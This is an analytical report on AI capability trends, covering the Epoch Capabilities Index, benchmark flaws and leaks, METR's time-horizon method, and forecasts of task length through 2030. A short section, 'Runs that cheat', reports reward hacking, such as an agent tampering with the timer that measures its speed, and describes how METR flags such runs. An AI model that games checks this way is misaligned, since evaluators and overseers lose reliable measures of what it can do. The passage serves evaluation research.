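Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 on its capability scale and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation uses no dates or training compute data, yet the best model's score has risen fairly steadily over time. Ho and colleagues found that capability on an early version of the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

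A single number predicts so many scores, which is some evidence of general ability, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. There may be an underlying factor, a little like IQ in people. Or companies may work on every major subject separately before each release, for example by buying training data for each, so that all the scores rise together without an underlying factor. The second explanation would weaken the argument, because abilities that no company is working on would then not improve.

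There is some evidence against it. AI has got better at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that companies are unlikely to have trained on. It also writes large programs nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. But both tasks have definite right answers, and Epoch AI is less sure how far the improvement extends to work that is harder to check.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

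Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and analyses the 17 that had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when they came out. It compares fitting one straight line to their scores with fitting two lines joined at the best-fitting date. Two lines fit better, with the join in April 2024. The highest ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.85 times (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines beat one in 80% to 90% of resamples of the 17 points, depending on how heavily the extra complexity was penalised.

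This kind of test is prone to false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar one on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, they detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they were looking for.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter method. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of the data. They scored each curve on how well it predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated this. They found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests). The best description was separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, with a sudden jump between them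 and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though the join in April 2024 is five months before o1-preview. The earlier analysis forced its two lines to meet, so if scores jumped in September, the best fit would probably put the join some months before the jump.

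The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed one. Epoch AI also points out that WeirdML gives a model just five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The three measures that did show a speed-up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up is therefore better evidence about tasks with checkable answers than about AI in general.

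*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so claims such as "twice as fast" depend on how the statistician built the scale. It also raises the possibility that the ECI and time horizons both accelerated in 2024 because of a shared flaw, in which case their agreement would not confirm anything. This is plausible, since people design benchmarks with current models in mind and both measures rely heavily on tasks that computers can grade.

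The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also has no score that marks AGI, so extending it to 2030 would not show whether AI will have reached AGI by then. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to add human scores but had difficulty because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

If the 2024 speed-up is real, it weakens the case for rescaling. Forecasters who relied on the old trend guessed too low because the trend changed, and those who now use the steeper trend have no reason to correct for that change again. The pace has not clearly risen a second time. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5 about 13 months earlier, which is again about 15 points a year.

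### Flawed tests, leaks and targeted training

Benchmark saturation makes AI progress look slower than it is. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that scores on the MMLU exam rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the exam's questions contain errors, so a system cannot score much above 93% without cheating, and small differences near that ceiling may be noise.

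Flawed questions probably also explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the 88% that AI Digest's respondests expected for 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4%, such as tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved all but those roughly 82 flawed problems would score about 84%, so the forecasters may have overestimated the score without overestimating AI's coding ability.

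Models can score higher on a benchmark when its problems have leaked into their training data. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, which companies use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the wording or official solution of at least some problems. Leaks may also affect other benchmarks. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% of them reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams.

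The best way to check whether leaked questions have raised a model's score is to test it on new ones. ExploitBench tests whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but 39% on a version made from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the old version and 5.5% on the new one. Leaks may explain only part of these drops, because the new version may also be harder. Still, the old version made both models look more capable than the new one did, and it showed a smaller gap between them, 21.5 points instead of 33.5.

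There is no sign that a leak affected scores on FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

A company can also raise its scores without any leak by training on problems that resemble the benchmark. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights do this more aggressively. Among the leading companies, specialisation looks modest. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, a difference of about five months of progress at the recent pace. This comparison can't rule out a much larger gap between these two subjects and work that is hard to grade.

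### Harder replacements

Defenders of the argument have a good reply to most of these doubts. Whenever critics have called a benchmark too easy, too narrow or too familiar, researchers have built a harder one, and AI has soon done well on that too.

| Benchmark | Earlier best or notable score | Best reported score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 13.4%, early 2025 | 65.0%, with tools |
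| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13%, GPT-5 Pro, released October 2025 | 97.6%, corrected version |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) | under 1%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |

ARC-AGI-3 is the most impressive case, because its designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. Players have to work out the rules and goal of each game by experiment, and people can solve all of the games. The two scores in the table are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes between moves and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning. With that software, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

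This is strong evidence against the view that AI only repeats what it has seen, but weaker evidence that nothing important is missing. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) finds that the usual format for a reasoning test (text only, easy to grade, a few hours' work for an expert) no longer produces tests that are hard enough. Success on such tests doesn't show how well AI would do on work that takes longer or is difficult to grade.

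Progress is also uneven among the newer tests. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's results rose by 42 percentage points on Terminal-Bench Science but by less than five on each of four tests in biology, medicine and chemistry.

By August 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out, AI had made little progress on at least one ability, learning from experience. In EBR-bench, Epoch AI has AI models play a long strategic board game repeatedly. The models play reasonably well from the start but have hardly improved with practice. People get better at their jobs largely by doing them, so a forecaster who thinks this kind of learning is still many years away can accept every score in the table and still predict a late date for AGI.

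## How the length of tasks that AI can complete is measured

METR's time horizon is easier to relate to people's work than a benchmark score or a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, neither of which shows how near AI is to doing anybody's job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the paper's method predicts that the AI will succeed half the time.

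A task's length is measured by how long it takes a person, not how long the AI runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results for successive models, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a twelve-hour horizon may therefore need only a few hours for a task that takes a person twelve hours, and its horizon does not mean that it can work unsupervised for twelve hours.

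### From tasks to a curve

The first version of the test had 170 tasks in three groups. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. They include fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script to convert data between two formats after working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). The other seven are the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, which take eight hours each. A computer can score all of them. METR also wants each task to be one connected piece of work, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

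METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities varying by large factors. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

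The people whose times set the task lengths had not seen the code before, so the lengths are closer to what a new employee would need than an experienced one. Kwa and colleagues examined this difference using a few real fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Based on that small sample, a task that takes a newcomer twelve hours might take someone who knows the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

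Next, AI agents attempt every task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's later tests. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the human level. For RE-Bench, this is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

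P is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and b is a slope that determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of times t would have to double to reach h. When t equals h, the difference is zero and P is 50%. The equation has the same form as the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans instead of inferring it from AI scores.

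If an AI has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so P is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so P is 23%. P reaches 80% when the slope times the number of doublings below the horizon is about 1.39. At this slope, that takes 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

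The time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI, and a predicted success rate of 50% can hide a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% horizon is also not a fully independent measurement, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that an AI that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Its new successes make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve drops to 80% sooner. The essay *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* disputes the published 80% horizons and puts the error at an order of magnitude.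 Forecasters who choose the 80% horizon because it sounds closer to real reliability are therefore using a less dependable estimate than the 50% horizon.

### Doubling times from the first two suites

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force the growth to be exponential. In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

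Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are easier for AI than their length suggests, every model's horizon will be overestimated by a similar factor, which barely changes the doubling time.

Changing the tasks can still change the slope of the trend. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR used mostly the same AI models in both calculations, but the horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

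The choice of starting date makes a larger difference. On the revised suite, the doubling time is 89 days for models released since 2024. It is still about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, although METR reused earlier scores for the oldest models instead of retesting them. People who quote a doubling time of seven, four or three months may all be describing the same data.

| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
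|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All of these figures come from the 228-task suite. The first five are the January estimates.

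The software used to run the model also affects the estimate a little. METR moved to a different testing system for the revision and compared it with the old one on the original tasks. The estimated time horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of the differences could have been noise, but o3 did significantly better on the old system.

### Near the top of the suite

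To find the task length at which an AI's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually solves and some that it usually fails. By February 2026, METR had almost no tasks left that Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed. Cotra notes that the model reliably solved even four of the software tasks longer than eight hours. When an AI usually fails so few tasks, the success-rate curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the data.

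Small differences in the results then have a large effect on the estimated horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and the curve has a slope of 0.6 and passes through the AI's success rate on those tasks. An AI that solves 12 of them has an estimated horizon of 26 hours. Solving 14 raises the estimate to 43 hours, and solving 16 raises it to 79 hours, about three times the estimate for 12.

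The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down because the suite has enough medium-length tasks to rule out a horizon of two hours, but very few that could rule out one of 50 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

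The method of analysis also starts to matter more. METR (2026) found a mistake in its regularisation, a standard technique for keeping fitted numbers from becoming extreme. Correcting it in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing task suite.

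### The November 2026 suite

METR responded with a new task suite, TH2, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. AI did worse on METR's separate tests of judgement.

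*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that on the new suite, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the January suite's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the new suite gives no clear sign that growth has slowed or sped up.

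The new level also fits the old trend, if the working week refers to the usual 50% horizon. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September takes about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. This check is rough because the two figures come from different suites and the one for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. A working week also falls between Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 hours and over 100. She was thinking of tasks like those in the old suite, and the more open-ended tasks in the new one may be harder for AI.

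Suites of longer tasks may run into a problem with the idea of task length. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But people can split a month-long software project into parts with written plans and records, and they often benefit from doing so. Perhaps, then, a month-long project is a collection of shorter tasks, and an AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size.

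Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no sense of the whole might itself take two months. But if it works even partly, the difference between a horizon of two weeks and one of six months would matter less than the difference between one minute and one hour. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. By that measure, a project that a team can easily divide would count as shorter than one that people have to do step by step.

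### Runs that cheat

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer that measures the speed. This is a particular problem for time horizons because the tasks are scored by software, which can only check what its designers thought to check.

METR deals with cheating at two stages. When it revised the suite in January 2026, one of its reasons for changing or removing tasks was that they were easy to cheat on. Then, after each new model completes its thousand or so runs, METR searches the records for suspicious ones, using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. They also look for the opposite error, where a run failed because the agent's token budget was too small. The whole evaluation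 usually takes at least one or two weeks, although the runs should take only about a day.

If an AI cheats on a task, counting the run as a success gives it credit for work it did not do, but counting it as a failure assumes that it could not have done the work honestly, which nobody has tested. This choice can change the estimated time horizon considerably when the AI is so capable that few tasks in the suite are still hard for it. In the example with 20 long tasks, suppose that two of the 14 successes came from cheating. The horizon is 43 hours if they count as successes and 26 hours if they count as failures.

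### Errors in the human timings

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, even though it often comes from timing a few people or from an expert's guess. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the 228-task suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, compared with about 12% in the original suite.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much uncertainty in the human times matters. Allowing for it widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. The bigger risk is that METR's times are all too short or all too long. If they were off by the typical difference between people doing the same task, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could be 5 hours or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

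Even an error by a factor of 2.3 would have a fairly small effect on timelines. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time, but could not test this without more data from METR. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and true growth would be faster than METR's figures show.

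METR estimates a task's length by averaging the time people took in successful attempts only, but people succeeded in just 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper. A task that most people fail can therefore look short if the few who succeed are quick. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the estimated task lengths increased and the AI horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

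The human testers' failures also mean that 50% is not as low a standard as it sounds. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task length at which AI is still more reliable than the human testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months over a period when METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. Comparing AI with people is sensible, but the faster doubling time is misleading. Both success rates fall as tasks get longer, and when two curves fall at similar rates, a small rise in one moves their crossing point a long way. Some of the human failures were also people giving up or running out of time, which is weak evidence of what they could have done with another day.

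### Whether every doubling is the same size

An exponential trend in time horizons would be less meaningful if some doublings were much easier than others. METR assumes in fitting its curve that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Their version was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks that had not been used to fit it.

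They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes a human, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. An AI that can do tasks that take a few minutes can therefore nearly do half-hour tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so the growth since 2023 includes this easy stretch, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up after GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, though. The growth also did not slow once AI was past the easy stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12, the horizon doubled every three to four months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about five months, still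 shorter than the seven months in the original paper.

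## Extending the task-length trend into the future

To turn the time-horizon trend into a date, a forecaster needs a current horizon, a doubling time and a target horizon. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, which is log₂(target horizon / current horizon). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings above that, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4.

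The table uses three of METR's doubling times: seven months for the whole period since 2019, 4.3 months for models since 2023 on the January 2026 suite, and a reported 3.6 months on the November 2026 suite.

| Doubling time | Working week (40 hours) | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | February 2027 | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 4.3 months | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
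| 3.6 months | August 2026 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of doubling time changes the projected date for tasks that take a working month by 13 months, and for tasks that take a working year by just over two years. The starting point is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, starting from the bottom of that interval would make every date five months later, and starting from the top would make every date almost 11 months earlier. An error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount, but an error in the doubling time shifts later dates by more.

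*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to the same task lengths. It refits the line to 10,000 random resamples of the AI models and reports the resulting range of dates. As the paper acknowledges, this range reflects variation between the models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. Each fit is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the range doesn't account for the possibility that growth will slow down or speed up.

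### The projections against later results

Forecasts of when AI agents will complete week-long tasks can already be tested. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend held, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasted. According to the report that Faisal cites, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That date is at the very start of the faster range.

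Starting from Opus 4.6, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of 24 hours in September 2026. The two faster doubling times would have given 37 and 46 hours, so a result of about 40 hours doesn't show which of the two fits better. Because the figure for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain, a comparison over a longer period is safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. Growth from one hour to 40 in 19 months requires a doubling every 3.6 months, or every 3.0 to 4.3 months given the confidence interval for its horizon. A seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of only six and a half hours by September 2026.

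The comparison uses measurements from two different task suites, and an earlier change of suite shifted some models' estimated horizons by more than half. But the comparison spans more than five doublings, and an error of that size would account for less than one of them. Recent models' horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend, so a forecaster who still uses that trend is in effect predicting a slowdown.

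### Arguments for faster-than-exponential growth

If the doubling time is constant, the horizon keeps growing but is always finite. Some forecasters think this can't be right, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI will exist one day, the doubling time has to shrink before then.

If the next doubling after February 2026 took 4.3 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working month in April 2027. That is only two months earlier than with a constant doubling time, so the two assumptions would be hard to tell apart in the first year of data. The horizon would reach a working year in January 2028, eight months earlier than with a constant doubling time. It would become infinite in September 2029, because 4.3 + 3.87 + 3.48 + ... adds up to 43 months, whereas with a constant doubling time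 it would never become infinite.

The argument from infinity is weak, however, because it assumes that AI will reach an infinite horizon. The same reasoning could equally show that AI can't reach one on the present trend. A vastly superhuman AI also doesn't need an infinite horizon. It might succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person a thousand years, and fail on longer ones.

A better argument is that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. A ten-hour project requires skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that a one-hour task hardly tests, but a ten-week project may require little that a one-week project doesn't. This seems to be true for people, since employers use week-long trials to choose staff who will stay for years, and the trials are reasonably informative. They are much less informative about AI, which can already pass many work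 trials for jobs it can't do. METR's day-long tasks also resemble a work trial more than a day in the job, so even if the doublings do become easier at some length of real work, that point may correspond to a much longer task length on METR's scale.

Nguyen and Fithian found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The time horizon of an AI improving at a steady rate will grow quickly through such a range. The data end at 30 hours, so we don't know whether there is another such range beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly straight relationship between task length and difficulty should continue there. The curve could as easily get steeper, which would slow the growth in horizons.

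They also estimated a single ability score for each AI without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. This makes the exponential trend more credible as a record of steady improvement across the whole suite. But it also means a forecast for 2028 depends on both a prediction that ability will keep rising at this rate and a guess about how many hours of human work each further step will be worth.

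Some of the evidence on that conversion comes from how agents fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results fit a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. The 50% horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and the agent has to halve its failure rate to double its horizon. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is

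S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale of the task lengths the agent can manage. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has accepted that the failure rate probably isn't constant.

If that is right, doubling the horizon gets easier as agents' κ falls toward the human value of 0.37. An agent with a κ of 0.7 has to cut its failure rate by 38% to double its horizon, while one with the human value has to cut it by only 23%.

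*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that the data can't show this, because the same curve appears if tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might fail 50% of the time in each hour of a hard task and 5% of the time in each hour of an easy one. If it attempts equal numbers of both, it fails on 27.5% of the tasks in the first hour. By the fourth hour it has already failed most of the hard tasks, so it fails on only about 11% of all the tasks that remain, although it hasn't become more reliable on either kind. The objection removes one of the better reasons for expecting faster growth, though it doesn't rule such growth out.

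The record so far doesn't settle whether task horizons are growing faster than exponentially or whether their growth sped up once, around 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. That looks like a steady fall, but a single change of pace would produce similar numbers, and Epoch AI found that such a break fitted the horizon data slightly better than smoothly accelerating curves did. After a single break the doubling time should stay where it is, while under faster-than-exponential growth it should keep falling. The January suite gave 89 days for models since 2024 and the November suite gives about 110, so there is no sign yet of a further fall, though the change of suite could obscure one.

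At least one curve of this kind was too steep. A graph published with *AI 2027* projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the scenario's model. The horizon did not reach three hours until April 2026. But the graph contained an error, so its failure is stronger evidence against that curve than against faster-than-exponential growth in general.

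### The case for an S-shaped curve

Many technologies grow exponentially at first, then slow and level off, which gives an S-shaped curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data fit this shape at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

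An S-curve of this type is exactly halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point in Ge and colleagues' curve and had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on the suite they used, so their ceiling can't have been much above twice that, or about four and a half hours. The revised suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which would put the ceiling at about seven hours. Their paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February METR added Opus 4.6 to its results, and its horizon of about 12 hours (after a correction in March) was already above the simple S-curve's ceiling. By September the longest horizon was about 40 hours.

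Their fitting method partly explains why. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Being wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of ten then adds almost nothing to the total error, because its horizon was two seconds, and the last few models determine the curve. The S-curve had a far smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but they had fitted it to minimise that quantity, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR objects to fitting an S-curve before growth has visibly slowed, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

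Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for what a language model can do without reasoning and one for what reasoning adds. The turning points were November 2024 for the underlying language models and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives only about seven hours by that July, so actual horizons passed both forecasts long before the two were due to separate. The growth from 12 hours to about 40 between February and September doesn't look like levelling off either.

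The idea behind the model is still reasonable. If AI progress is a series of technologies that each mature and run out, the total can look exponential for years, but only while new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that nobody could rule out a plateau by looking at the graph, though they did not claim to have shown that one was coming. In their view, the main question was whether there would be another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A forecaster who extends the exponential to 2030 is implicitly assuming that there will be.

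### Whether the recent pace can last

Most explanations of the faster growth since 2024 involve reinforcement learning. Software scores every task in METR's original suites, so reinforcement learning should raise time horizons more than it raises most other measures of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than to companies putting in more research effort.

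If scaling up reinforcement learning caused the recent faster pace, that pace may not last, because part of the gain came from starting small. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning. Increasing that amount tenfold raises total training computation by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by a further 83%, and a third would multiply it by more than five. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips, and the doubling time for task length might return to something like seven months. Longer tasks make this worse, since an agent often has to finish a task before a computer can check whether it succeeded, so each lesson requires more computation.

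Larger amounts of reinforcement learning haven't always had dramatic effects. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that this would lead to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but he found that progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

If growth slowed in September 2026, with the horizon at 40 hours, to the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would still reach a working month in November 2027 and a working year around the end of 2029. The working month would come about five months earlier than in the first row of the table because of the fast growth of the past two years.

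AI may also have become a cause of the growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3). METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. This would be a reason to expect the fast trend to continue or steepen even as reinforcement learning gets more expensive. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

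### Which horizon would automate software engineering

Even with a perfect forecast of the horizon in 2028, we would not know whether AI could replace software engineers by then. Kwa and colleagues chose the working month as their milestone and predicted in 2025 that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Automating many tasks is much less than automating the whole job, and there are several reasons to think the job requires more than a 50% horizon of one month.

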